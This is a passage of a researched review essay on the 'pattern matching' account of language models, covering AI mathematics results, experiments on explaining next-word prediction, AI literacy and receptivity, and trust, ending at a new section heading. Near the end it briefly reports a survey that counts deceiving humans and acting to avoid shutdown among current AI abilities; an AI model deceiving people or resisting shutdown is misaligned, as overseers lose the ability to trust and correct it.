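Suppose a model must choose which of several roads out of a town square leads to a certain village. In training, once the solution shown to the model has revealed the first step, the model can predict every later step by following the road. It can therefore do well on most of the training without learning to choose the right road, which it must do unaided when someone uses it. This is a better argument than "it only predicts words" because it identifies a particular ability and explains why the training fails to produce it. The limitation it describes is also easier to overcome. The same paper discusses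 evidence that models can learn some otherwise unlearnable tasks if their training examples spell out the intermediate steps.

### New results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that a model can only repeat or average what people have written, because mathematicians can check a result and compare it with the best earlier one. Lin describes systems that combine a language model with a program that scores the model's attempts. One of them, FunSearch, discovered new mathematical constructions. Another, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search, which builds new attempts from the better earlier ones. On 67 problems, it rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several.

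The improved solutions can't be copies of known ones, because they are better than any of them, and an average of earlier solutions is unlikely to beat the best one. A program can score the solutions, so fluent prose can't make them seem better than they are. A language model can therefore contribute to original mathematics even though it produces text by predicting tokens.

These solutions may still be pattern matching in the sense that they recombine methods from earlier papers, as much human mathematics does. But if "recombining patterns" includes improving on the best solution anyone had found, the phrase no longer implies much of a limit. Millière and Buckner point out that many empiricist philosophers, including David Hume, have thought that flexibly copying abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of creativity.

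These results are weaker evidence of what a language model can do by itself. Lin attributes the novelty to the search and the scoring, not to the model alone. He adds that this approach works best where a program can score or check each attempt, and less well where people disagree about what counts as success.

Low-level details can still explain particular weaknesses. GPT-3 processed "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this quirk explains much of the difficulty language models can have with multi-digit sums. It may also explain some of the arithmetic mistakes Ted Chiang noticed in GPT-3. Knowing about the quirk gave users a reason to check the model's sums, but not to conclude that no language model could do arithmetic.

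### Why some critics still find the account apt

Critics can accept these results and still defend the pattern-matching account as a guide to most AI writing. In mathematics, a program can often reject a faulty answer before anyone relies on it, but there is no equivalent check for a history essay or a medical leaflet. As Millière and Buckner acknowledge, models trained only on prediction have no built-in preference for truth. Fine-tuning with human preferences moves them towards answers that people rate highly, which can include answers with mistakes the raters didn't notice.

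These critics can also point out that most companies don't publish their training data, so a reader usually can't tell whether a model produced a good answer by applying a rule or by following a close example in that data. Researchers have recovered nearly whole novels from models, after defendants in copyright cases had called memorisation a rare "bug". A model that can reproduce a novel might also reproduce the solution to an exam question, and the answer would look the same as one it had worked out.

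OLMo's behaviour in the study by Saakyan and colleagues also fits the critics' case, because its writing made less sense as its wording became less familiar. If that holds more widely, readers should check for errors most carefully where a text departs from what many people have already written, as with an obscure date or an unusual reference. They can follow this advice without believing that a model can only repeat or average its training text.

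## An experiment that taught people about next-word prediction

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the closest experimental test of whether the pattern-matching explanation changes people's attitudes to AI in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed some Americans a short video about next-word prediction and others a different video or none. They then asked everyone what they thought of language models, and in a second study they also tested how much people relied on a model's answers.

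The two studies provide evidence on whether learning how a model works changes the abilities people attribute to it, how much they trust it and how much they rely on it. Participants did not judge any stories or articles, and the researchers did not ask whether they felt threatened by AI.

### Three videos about the same software

Each of the three videos lasted less than five minutes. They shared a narrator, a visual style and most of their introduction and ending, and all three explained that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. They differed in whether they presented models as machines, tools or companions. Chen and colleagues took these categories from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining a thing by its physical workings, by its purpose, and by its beliefs and intentions.

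The machine video covered next-word prediction, the random choice among likely words, and training on existing text. It also introduced attention, which a model uses to pick up clues from the text it is continuing. In "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", "favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down the likely places. The software might then pick "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains", so the same prompt can produce different answers.

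The video fairly summarized pretraining and generation but left out fine-tuning and tools. It was also much milder than the slogans. The narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but did not call them parrots or say that they understand nothing.

The tool video listed uses for language models, such as summarising text and practising for job interviews, and gave advice on writing prompts. The narrator of the companion video said talking to a model was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by calling models "social and intelligent beings". The model appeared as a robot in the companion video and as a plain box in the other two.

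Viewers of the tool video also heard that models pick up statistical patterns in written language and that chance makes their answers vary. They therefore got a brief version of the pattern-matching explanation, and the machine video mainly added detail about how prediction works. Neither viewers of the companion video nor people who watched no video heard about patterns or prediction during the study, though some in both groups had probably heard about them elsewhere.

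### What changed after one video

For the first study, in November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited US adults who had no background in computer science and rated their knowledge of AI as basic at best. After excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check, they had 470 participants, a little under 120 in each of the four groups. About 94% had at least a bachelor's degree and two-thirds were women, so the sample does not represent US adults as a whole.

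Participants rated large language models (LLMs) on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). These included doing computations, remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the capacities into three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. They also asked single questions about other attitudes, including how much participants agreed with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs".

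| Average rating out of 7 | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities | Companion video: 2.76 | Other three groups: 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | Companion video: 5.00 | Other three groups: 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | Companion video: 2.15 | Other three groups: 1.62 |
| Confidence in these ratings | Any video: 4.95 | No video: 4.47 |
| Trust in results | Tool video: 4.77 | Companion video: 4.31 |
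| Confidence in using models | Tool video: 5.39; machine video: 5.15 | No video: 4.70 |
| Overall feeling about models | Machine video: 4.98 | No video: 4.48 |

Only the companion video changed which mental capacities people thought language models had. The instructions told viewers to draw on what they learned from the video, so some may have been repeating the lesson rather than reporting a new belief. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating its words.

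Trust was highest after the tool video and lowest after the companion video, even though companion viewers attributed the most mental ability to the models. People who had learned about next-word prediction and people who had watched no video both fell in between, so the lesson had no clear effect on trust.

People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video, and they were more confident that they could get models to do what they wanted. Learning about next-word prediction may not have been the reason, because the tool video raised confidence in using models at least as much. Every video also began by describing how popular these models had become and what a huge impact they were having, so a cheerful video about some other aspect of the software might have worked just as well.

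Taken together, viewers of the three videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities. One video told people that a chatbot could truly care about them, so greater confidence didn't mean that viewers were better informed. Similarly, Elsayed and Verheyen found that students felt they understood ChatGPT better after reading a warning about AI-generated text, although the warning hadn't explained ChatGPT.

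### Whether the lesson made models seem less capable

The first study offers little support for Weizenbaum's expectation that people would think less of a program once someone had explained it plainly. People who had watched no video gave the 40 capacities an average rating of 2.44, and the average for the no-video, machine and tool groups combined was 2.40, so a large fall after the machine video is unlikely. Emotional ratings were already too low to drop much, but cognitive ratings were around the middle of the scale and could have fallen considerably.

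The experiment could have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss of esteem than against a small one.

Answers to another question suggest why the lesson did not have the effect Weizenbaum described, in which a disappointed observer thinks "I could have written that". Chen and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that they could learn simple programming of language models with training, and the answers did not differ reliably between the groups. The machine video made the process easier to follow without making it seem like something viewers could have built. Viewers also learned from it that a person would need thousands of years to read as much text as a model learns from, which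 is more likely to impress people than to disappoint them.

A dismissive slogan might have a different effect, because people may respond mostly to the word "just" or "only" in it. Researchers could test this by showing one group the machine video and another group the same video with an added claim that models therefore cannot reason. Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results apply to teaching people about next-word prediction, not to dismissing it.

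Ratings of mental capacities are also only a rough measure of how capable people think a model is. A solicitor could give a model the lowest score for having intentions and imagining things, and still think it drafts a better letter than most trainees.

### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, none of whom used language models more than twice a week. They added a test of reliance, in which each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

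Every question had two possible answers and was obscure enough that few people would know the right one. Theta was correct half the time. Separately, half of its answers contained a contradiction, usually somewhere in the middle of a paragraph of about 100 words. One question asked whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a Jamaican city that sank in an earthquake in 1692. Each participant who got this question saw one of four answers, summarised here:

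| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, and organised dives visit the ruins | Yes, but the government has completely banned diving there |
| Incorrect | No, because the water is too deep | No, but the area is a popular diving destination |

The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta when both gave the same answer. By this measure, the videos made no overall difference to reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 75.8% of the time if they had watched no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

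The machine video did lead people to rely less on contradictory answers. Across all four groups, participants agreed with 85.15% of Theta's consistent answers and 62.33% of its contradictory ones. Machine-video viewers agreed with 87.26% and 57.05%, respectively. Their overall reliance stayed the same because they also relied slightly more than average on the consistent answers.

Chen and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, so exponentiating its coefficients shows how the odds change. A contradiction multiplied the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 0.35 (e^−1.054) for people who had watched no video and by about 0.19 (e^(−1.054 − 0.587)) for those who had watched the machine video. The −0.587 is the extra effect of the machine video (standard error 0.206, p = 0.004). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

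The researchers suggest that presenting models as machines helps people stay alert. Someone who has just learned that a model writes one word at a time may find it easier to believe that the end of a paragraph contradicts the beginning, and so read more carefully. The experiment is the best evidence in either study that learning the mechanism changes behaviour, but it is only one experiment, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes after the video.

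Relying less on contradictory answers didn't necessarily make participants more accurate, because half of those answers were correct. Across all participants, accuracy was about 45% whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the true answers were surprising. Theta was also much less reliable than chatbots usually are, and people might spot contradictions less readily when they are rare.

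Using Theta affected some people's opinions of language models. The researchers randomly assigned participants to rate ten of the mental capacities either before or after the questions. After the tool video, people who had already used Theta rated cognitive capacities at 4.79, compared with 5.33 for those who hadn't. After the companion video, the figures were 5.41 and 5.83. The difference was not reliable across all four groups combined, but it suggests that working with a model that makes obvious mistakes can lower people's opinion of it more than learning how it works does.

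The companion video had much the same effect on ratings as it had nine months earlier, but average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two studies. Chen and colleagues think this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. They had also switched from selecting people who said they knew little about AI to selecting people who seldom used it, which could account for some of the drop.

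### Attributed intelligence and reliance

In the second study, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models also agreed with Theta more often. Attributing emotional capacities made no detectable difference. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a related pattern in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They had 410 people rate a model's mental states, then let them revise their decisions using its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took it less often.

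These correlations suggest that if an explanation made people think a model was less intelligent, they would rely on it less. The companion video tested the reverse. It raised ratings of cognitive capacities by about half a point in the first study and raised them again in the second, but its viewers did not rely on Theta more than anyone else. Perhaps the video also made models seem more emotional, and the two effects cancelled out. Or good experiences with chatbots may lead people both to think of them as intelligent and to take their advice, in which case changing what people think about a chatbot's mind would not necessarily change whether they take its advice.

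### Calling it "automatic pattern matching"

People more often come across descriptions of AI in a line of advertising or a news report than in a five-minute lesson. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such short descriptions affect trust. Bender, one of the researchers, has long argued against describing software in human terms.

The researchers invented eight pairs of products, including two self-driving vehicles, two legal advisers, and two language tutors or similar teaching aids. They wrote a human-like description and a plainer one for every product, each in fewer than 80 words. The human-like descriptions presented the software as thinking, acting independently or communicating, or used biological terms such as "neural networks". Each of the 954 participants chose between the two products in every pair, one described in human-like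 terms and the other plainly.

When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, 2,544 of their 4,985 choices (51%) were for the one described in human-like terms. So small a difference could easily be due to chance. The participants' comments suggest that they thought more about what the products did than about how they were described. Some distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm, such as a vehicle that carried goods instead of passengers.

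The descriptions of one product came close to a direct test of the pattern-matching account. Cameron, a personal assistant, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one description and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. In the first of the study's two rounds, 81 people chose Cameron when it had the human-like description and 61 when it had the plain one. In both rounds, people preferred human-like wording for the pair of personal assistants that included Cameron, but only when choosing for themselves, not when judging which product would give its users better results.

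This is weak evidence that the words "pattern matching" reduce trust. Inie and colleagues changed the wording to test human-like language in general, not this phrase, and they made so many comparisons that some would favour one description by chance. They also found that the plain wording misled some people. One participant worried that Cameron might miss urgent emails but would trust it with personal data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that Cameron was AI. Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the description had only renamed them "weighted networks".

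The technical wording raised these two people's trust because it kept them from recognizing the product as AI. Someone who has never connected "pattern matching" with AI may think the phrase describes older, more predictable software. The phrase can make AI seem less impressive only to people who know it refers to AI.

### Telling people that a chatbot has no motives

Some of the users Shi and colleagues interviewed said that a chatbot only predicts text, so it could not want to persuade anyone. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how beliefs about a chatbot's motives affect people's interactions with it. Before 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot, the researchers told each person that it had either caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Some talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, and others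 to a much simpler one based on ELIZA.

People who believed the chatbot cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. People's prior beliefs made more difference with GPT-3 than with the ELIZA-style program, perhaps because a more fluent chatbot can give answers that fit whatever the user expects.

Only 44% of the participants who were told that the chatbot was manipulative came to believe it. Comparing participants by what they believed afterward is therefore not a clean experiment, since those already inclined to like chatbots may have been readier to believe that this one cared.

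In this study, people who believed a chatbot was caring trusted it more, whereas Chen and colleagues found the lowest trust among people who had watched a video presenting models as caring companions. The two studies measured different kinds of trust. A person looking for emotional support has good reason to want a chatbot that cares. Chen and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a model's results, which warmth does little to improve. Warmth might even lower that trust if a chatbot that acts like a friend seems less objective.

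### Showing ten answers at once

Researchers can show people several answers to one question instead of telling them that a language model draws its answers by chance. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) expected that this would make people less inclined to treat the model as a knowledgeable person and help them trust it more appropriately.

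The researchers asked 19 people at one university, mostly graduate students, to read answers that GPT-4 had written at a temperature of 1. Each participant considered the same question three times, once with a single answer, once with ten, and once with another ten in which colours marked the similarities. After each round, participants rated their trust in the AI and how human it seemed. The differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 19 people could have detected only large ones.

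The interviews showed that some participants checked the ten answers against each other. The researchers had hoped for this, but it could make participants trust the model more. One person who had asked who invented the light bulb said the overlap between the answers "makes me feel like it's pretty reliable". Another thought differences between the answers showed how much the model knew and "whether some of the facts are true or not".

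When a model's samples agree, the model gives that answer a high probability, but the answer can still be wrong. One of the questions was a logic puzzle that asks which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have one, and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce from one round, eight begin by naming Keira and only two begin with Clarissa, the right answer.

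Seeing answers vary therefore doesn't teach people what the variation means. The machine video explained why answers vary, but these participants had to work it out themselves, and some treated the ten samples as ten independent sources.

### Warning people about a system's limits

Developers could also tell people where a system fails instead of how it works. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with an AI system that estimates from a photograph whether a skin mark is melanoma, a type of cancer. The system classifies images rather than writing text, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

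The researchers randomly assigned 418 people in the UK to one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples of the system's predictions. Three others added examples in which the system was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and included a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction even though the skin was the same. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions.

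People who had read the warning trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. The warning may not have caused this difference, because the group that read it had also received the most information, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning. On a separate questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the introductions made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for participants' existing attitudes and knowledge.

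Ventura and colleagues wanted people's trust to match how well the system performed. Whether the warning helped depended on which measure of performance they used, and they found no evidence that the match improved over the 15 predictions. They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. The difference was small in the raw trust ratings, where the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for a further 5.4%.

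## Whether knowing more about AI reduces awe, fear and use

A five-minute video adds only a little to what someone knows about AI, but researchers can also compare people who already know a lot about it with people who know little. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, *Journal of Marketing*, 2025) reports seven studies that did this. People who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, or to have it do a task instead of a person. The researchers call this willingness AI receptivity.

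When the researchers polled 301 people online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted that they would want to use it less. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The researchers had also expected a positive link. According to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), an interview with Longoni, they first saw the negative link between knowing about AI and wanting to use it while checking their knowledge test for a different project. They assumed they had made a mistake, but kept getting the same result when they repeated the study.

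### How knowledge could make AI less magical

Their theory is about tasks that seem to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour:

1. Someone sees AI predict whether people will find a joke funny.
2. If they don't know how software could do this without a sense of humour, they assume it has one, and the performance seems magical.
3. The magic inspires awe, which makes them keener to use AI.

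Someone who knows that AI can match patterns in jokes doesn't have to assume it has a sense of humour. Its jokes seem less magical to them, so they feel less awe and are less keen to use AI. The researchers compare this to finding out how a magic trick works. Tangermann's *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret* quotes Appel's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*: "Understanding that AI is just pattern-matching can strip away the emotional experience."

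Weizenbaum also thought that explaining a program would destroy its magic, but he expected people to think it less intelligent as well. In the newer theory, people can lose their awe of AI and still think it very capable.

The studies mostly measured AI literacy with two multiple-choice tests. The longer one has 25 questions, on topics such as what training data is for, where "the cloud" stores files, and who may see a patient's health records under US law. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the 17 questions in the shorter test, one for each skill on a published list. Neither test covers how a language model writes text, and the studies did not measure whether people believed the pattern-matching account. They therefore link general knowledge of AI and computing to awe, fear, willingness to use AI, and how capable people think it is. They don't directly test Appel's remark, and nobody in them rated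 a text for quality or trustworthiness.

Some of the marking is also debatable. On the shorter test, "pattern recognition" is a correct answer to what AI typically excels at, but "creativity" is not. Someone who loves AI poetry could answer "creativity" and lose a mark for the same opinion that makes them want to use AI. This can't explain the whole link, because Tully and colleagues also found it with the longer test and with the technical questions alone.

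### Students, essays and a poem about Venice

Of the seven studies, Study 2 is the most relevant to AI writing. In it, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and averaged 17 correct answers. Next, they read a short description of generative AI and a one-page report that ChatGPT had written about a recent war. They then said how they would use such a program, if it were free, for four assignments: an opinion piece on the ethics of vegetarianism, a report on how the First World War began, a poem about falling in love in Venice, and a story about the perils of adolescence.

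They answered on a five-point scale, where 1 meant not using AI, 2 meant using it only for ideas, 3 meant rewriting its draft, 4 meant correcting the draft's factual errors before handing it in, and 5 meant handing the draft in unchanged.

For each additional correct answer on the test, students rated their willingness to use AI 0.05 points lower on average (B = −0.05), or about half a point lower for ten more correct answers. Test scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in these ratings. Students with higher scores were also less likely to say they would use AI at all, so they weren't just planning to use it more carefully.

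Near the end, 41.9% of the students failed an attention check, a question about marital status that told them to ignore the question and choose "married". The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed, but failing was weakly related to test scores (r = 0.13), so they reported results for everyone. The link remained statistically significant when they excluded those students.

Careless answers can create a false link between knowing less about AI and being more enthusiastic about it. A student who clicks at random will do badly on the test and average 3 on the five-point scale. If careful students mostly choose 1 or 2, the random clickers will seem both less knowledgeable and more enthusiastic. The result among students who passed the check makes this explanation less likely, though one question won't catch every careless student.

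Students' willingness to hand in AI writing also depends on their views about cheating and their confidence in their own work, so it is a poor measure of trust.

### Whether magic accounts for the link

In Study 4, the researchers asked 1,006 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, how far they agreed with seven statements about magic, including that AI "seems like wizardry". Participants then said whether they would prefer a person or AI to do five tasks, including creating a recipe, planning a business and making up a funny story. Each additional correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI and a 0.09-point lower belief in its magic, both on seven-point scales.

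To find out how much of the link magic might account for, the researchers used mediation analysis:

1. They estimated how much belief in magic fell as test scores rose.
2. They estimated how much preference for AI rose with belief in magic among people with the same test score.
3. They multiplied the two figures to get the part of the link that runs through magic.
4. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varied.

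Magic accounted for between −0.01 and −0.03 of the total link of −0.10. That is roughly 10% to 30%, which is less than the researchers suggest when they say that magic explains the link.

The calculation also can't show which attitude came first, since people who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical. Another of the seven statements was that AI "seems to conjure answers out of thin air". Someone might agree with that because they know chatbots make things up.

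In a supplementary study that tested the idea more directly, researchers randomly assigned 1,032 adults to read about either the "enchanting and magical" or the "practical and efficient" world of AI-generated music. They then asked how likely people were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. The magical description made almost no difference (0.02 points out of 7), and the link between test scores and willingness did not differ reliably between the groups. This is evidence against the idea that seeing AI as magical makes people much more willing to use it, although reading one paragraph may not have changed how magical anyone thought AI was.

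### When the link reverses

For Study 7, the researchers made ten pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair came from the same field, but only one seemed to need distinctively human qualities. The researchers randomly assigned 1,006 people to rate one kind of task or the other.

| Field | Seems to need human qualities | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| News | Writing an opinionated editorial | Checking facts and sources |
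| Art | Painting an abstract picture of inner emotions | Copying a portrait from a photograph |
| Health care | Counselling people at the end of life | Analysing test results |

Each additional correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower for the first kind of task and 0.08 points higher for the second. So people who know more about AI are less willing to use it for some tasks and more willing to use it for others. For example, a newspaper reader who knows a lot about AI may be less willing than other readers to let it write the editorials, but more willing to let it check them.

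This fits the theory, because tasks that don't seem to need human qualities shouldn't seem magical to anyone. But the researchers report no ratings of magic for these tasks, and it may simply be that people who know more about AI have firmer views about which jobs suit it. On average, participants' preference for AI was 1.17 points lower for the human-seeming tasks. The study's figures imply a gap of about 1.7 points for people with fairly high scores (one standard deviation above average) and 0.6 for people with fairly low ones. People who were unsure or not paying attention would also have a small gap if they rated every task near the middle. Everyone had passed two attention checks before starting, so inattention is unlikely to be the main reason.

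### Less awe, more respect and less fear

Study 5 measured several attitudes separately. In it, 1,000 people took the 17-question test online and rated statements on seven-point scales. The last column below comes from the study's published statistics.

| Attitude | Change for each extra correct answer | Share of variation that test scores account for |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 | 4.5% |
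| AI inspires awe | −0.14 | 4.4% |
| AI is capable | +0.07 | 2.4% |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.09 | 1.3% |
| Interest in AI products and services | −0.04 | 0.5% |

People who knew more about AI felt less awe, but they thought it more capable of tasks such as composing a song, writing a news article and driving a car. They were also less afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. The differences are modest. Someone who got five more questions right would be expected to rate AI's capability 0.35 points higher and their fear 0.45 points lower.

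People can therefore lose their awe of AI without having a low opinion of it. An airline pilot may find flying less wondrous than a first-time passenger does, and still know much better what an aircraft can do.

These opposing attitudes also help explain why test scores had so little to do with interest in AI products. Less awe would make knowledgeable people less interested, while more respect for AI's capability and less fear would make them more interested. The negative link between knowledge and interest became stronger when the researchers controlled for perceived capability and fear.

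The finding about respect is less secure than the finding about awe. In a follow-up with 203 people, the researchers used the longer test and a different list of 26 tasks, and found no clear link between knowledge and judged capability (B = 0.01, p = 0.53). The finding about fear has some outside support. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports that among 1,482 students, those with higher AI literacy were less anxious about AI (r = −0.43). But Study 5 asked only about humanity in general, so it doesn't show whether copywriters who know more about AI are less worried about their jobs.

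The study mainly measured willingness to use AI. Only one of its four statements about AI products mentioned trust, and that one was about trusting companies that use AI. The study also compared people with different amounts of knowledge without teaching anyone anything. It therefore provides little evidence for the claim in the headline of Tangermann's article that people trust AI less the more they learn about it.

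### Writing assistants and other tools

In Study 3, the researchers asked 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. They averaged the five answers and found that people with lower test scores used AI more.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the published data and argued that this average combines very different habits. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, but for each other kind of tool, 65% to 78% had never used one. He therefore analysed writing assistants separately, using two sets of controls. Both included general knowledge, desire for independence and gender. His own set also included age and income, while the original set also included readiness to adopt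 new technology.

| Tools | With age and income | With readiness for technology |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | −0.090 (p = 0.387) | −0.290 (p = 0.010) |
| The other four kinds | −0.377 (p < 0.001) | −0.502 (p < 0.001) |

These coefficients, like those of Chen and colleagues, are changes in log odds, in this case per standard deviation increase in test score. The odds of using writing assistants more often fall by about 9% with the first set of controls, which could easily be chance, and by about 25% with the second. The odds of using the other tools more often fall by 31% or 39%.

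The choice of controls matters because people who know more about AI also tend to be keener on new technology, which makes them more likely to try a chatbot. This can hide a negative link between knowledge and use. The original controls compare people who are equally keen on technology, so the two results measure slightly different things. Neither result shows that knowledge is unrelated to the use of writing assistants, and Inouzhe Valdes warns against reading the first one that way. But the evidence for a link is much weaker for writing assistants than for the other tools.

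For those other tools, the link was mostly with whether people had ever tried them. Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the knowledge test and claim to use several products that most people have never tried. Random answers about writing assistants would stand out less, because so many people do use them. However, careless people would do badly on the general knowledge test too, and the link remained under both sets of controls, which accounted for that test.

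### Why a correlation cannot show what learning does

None of these studies changed how much anyone knew about AI, so they can't show that learning about it reduces awe or use. Tully and colleagues say that future research should test this, and Longoni told The Capitol Forum that their work was "purely descriptive". But in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) warn that education may reduce adoption by reducing awe, which assumes that knowledge is the cause.

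The attitude may come before the knowledge, as when someone who dislikes AI writing learns about it from its critics. A third factor could also affect both, since a person who enjoys working things out may learn more about AI and also prefer to write their own essays.

Study 1 compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI products in countries with more AI skills, which the researchers measured from job titles, courses and programming activity. The link shrank by about 40% when they accounted for life expectancy, education and income, using the United Nations' Human Development Index. A country's programmers and its poll respondents are also mostly different people, so a link between countries may not hold for individuals.

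In a study by Chen and colleagues, people randomly chosen to watch a short video about next-word prediction felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the marketers' summary, although a short video may have less effect than years of study.

### Knowing what AI can already do

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, point out that earlier findings are inconsistent on how AI knowledge affects people's reactions to AI systems. One reason is that researchers measure different kinds of knowledge. For example, *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* asked consumers whether they could "evaluate the pros and cons" of using AI, which measures their confidence as well as knowledge.

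The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has published a survey about knowledge of what AI can do. The survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 US adults, weighted to represent the population, in late September and early October 2025. The pollsters scored each person on 16 questions about AI's current abilities, such as whether it can translate correctly or feel genuine emotions. They put 24% of people in the high-scoring group, 61% in the middle and 15% in the lowest.

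They then asked about two future technologies. Expert-level AI would work independently and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI would far exceed the best professionals.

| Opinion | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Mass unemployment is a good reason not to | 67% | 61% | 53% |
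| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Expert-level AI should wait until it is proven safe, or never be developed | 71% | 58% | 45% |

People who knew more about AI were more likely to accept that its risks are serious, though greater knowledge went with less fear in Study 5. Both findings can be true because Study 5 measured whether people felt afraid of AI, while the pollsters asked whether a particular danger was a good reason not to build more advanced AI. Someone can think the risk of extinction is an excellent reason for caution without feeling afraid.

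The scoring may also have contributed to the difference. The pollsters count deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down among the abilities AI already has. People who know about these abilities have a specific reason to worry, which they wouldn't get from knowing what a decision tree is. High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to accept most of the benefits, so some of the gap may come from low scorers having no firm opinion either way.

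The result was different when people rated their own knowledge. Of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of those who scored low on the questions. Researchers relying on self-ratings could therefore have concluded that knowledge makes people less cautious.

### Knowing where chatbots fail

In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) tested knowledge more relevant to AI writing. They asked 568 US undergraduates 14 questions about generative AI, including how language models produce text, and had them rate how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks. In March 2024 they had given each task to three popular chatbots, five times each, so they could compare students' estimates with actual results. They counted a student as overestimating if the estimate was more than one point too high on a five-point scale.

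Students overestimated chatbots more often than they underestimated them. For example, 84% thought a chatbot was very likely to succeed at listing five words that each contain two a's, like "again", but the chatbots usually failed, offering words such as "banana", which has three. Students who scored one unit higher on measured knowledge, roughly one standard deviation, overestimated 6.35 percentage points less often on average. Frequent chatbot users tended to know more about chatbots, but they overestimated slightly more than less frequent users with equal knowledge.

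This may also be compatible with Study 5, where people who knew more about AI thought it more capable. Study 5 asked about tasks AI could mostly do, such as recommending music, while many of the students' overestimates concerned tasks chatbots did badly. Better-informed people could rate AI higher on the first kind of task and lower on the second because they judged both correctly.

The students' results don't quite establish that, because the main analysis covered only overestimates. A student who expected chatbots to fail at everything would never overestimate them, and computer science students did underestimate them more often than others did. The 2024 results are also out of date, because newer chatbots are much better at tasks like listing words. An answer that was too optimistic then might be correct now.

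The researchers also used a computer program to group students with similar answers. Students in one group, 28% of the sample, tended to say that language models search their data for answers but also do sums step by step as people do. They rated chatbots very likely to succeed at most of the tasks. This is some evidence that people who think chatbots look up answers expect more of chatbots. However, the program used the students' expectations as well as their explanations to form the groups, so it would tend to put optimistic students together whatever they believed about how chatbots work.

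## How readers judge a text once told that AI wrote it

Researchers can test how an author's identity affects readers by giving everyone the same text and changing only who they say wrote it. Any reliable difference in the ratings then comes from the label. Many of these experiments have found a disclosure penalty, meaning that readers rate a text lower when they learn that AI wrote it or helped to write it.

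These experiments show how readers react to being told that AI wrote a text, but most of them didn't record how those readers thought AI writes.

### Sixteen experiments with one basic design

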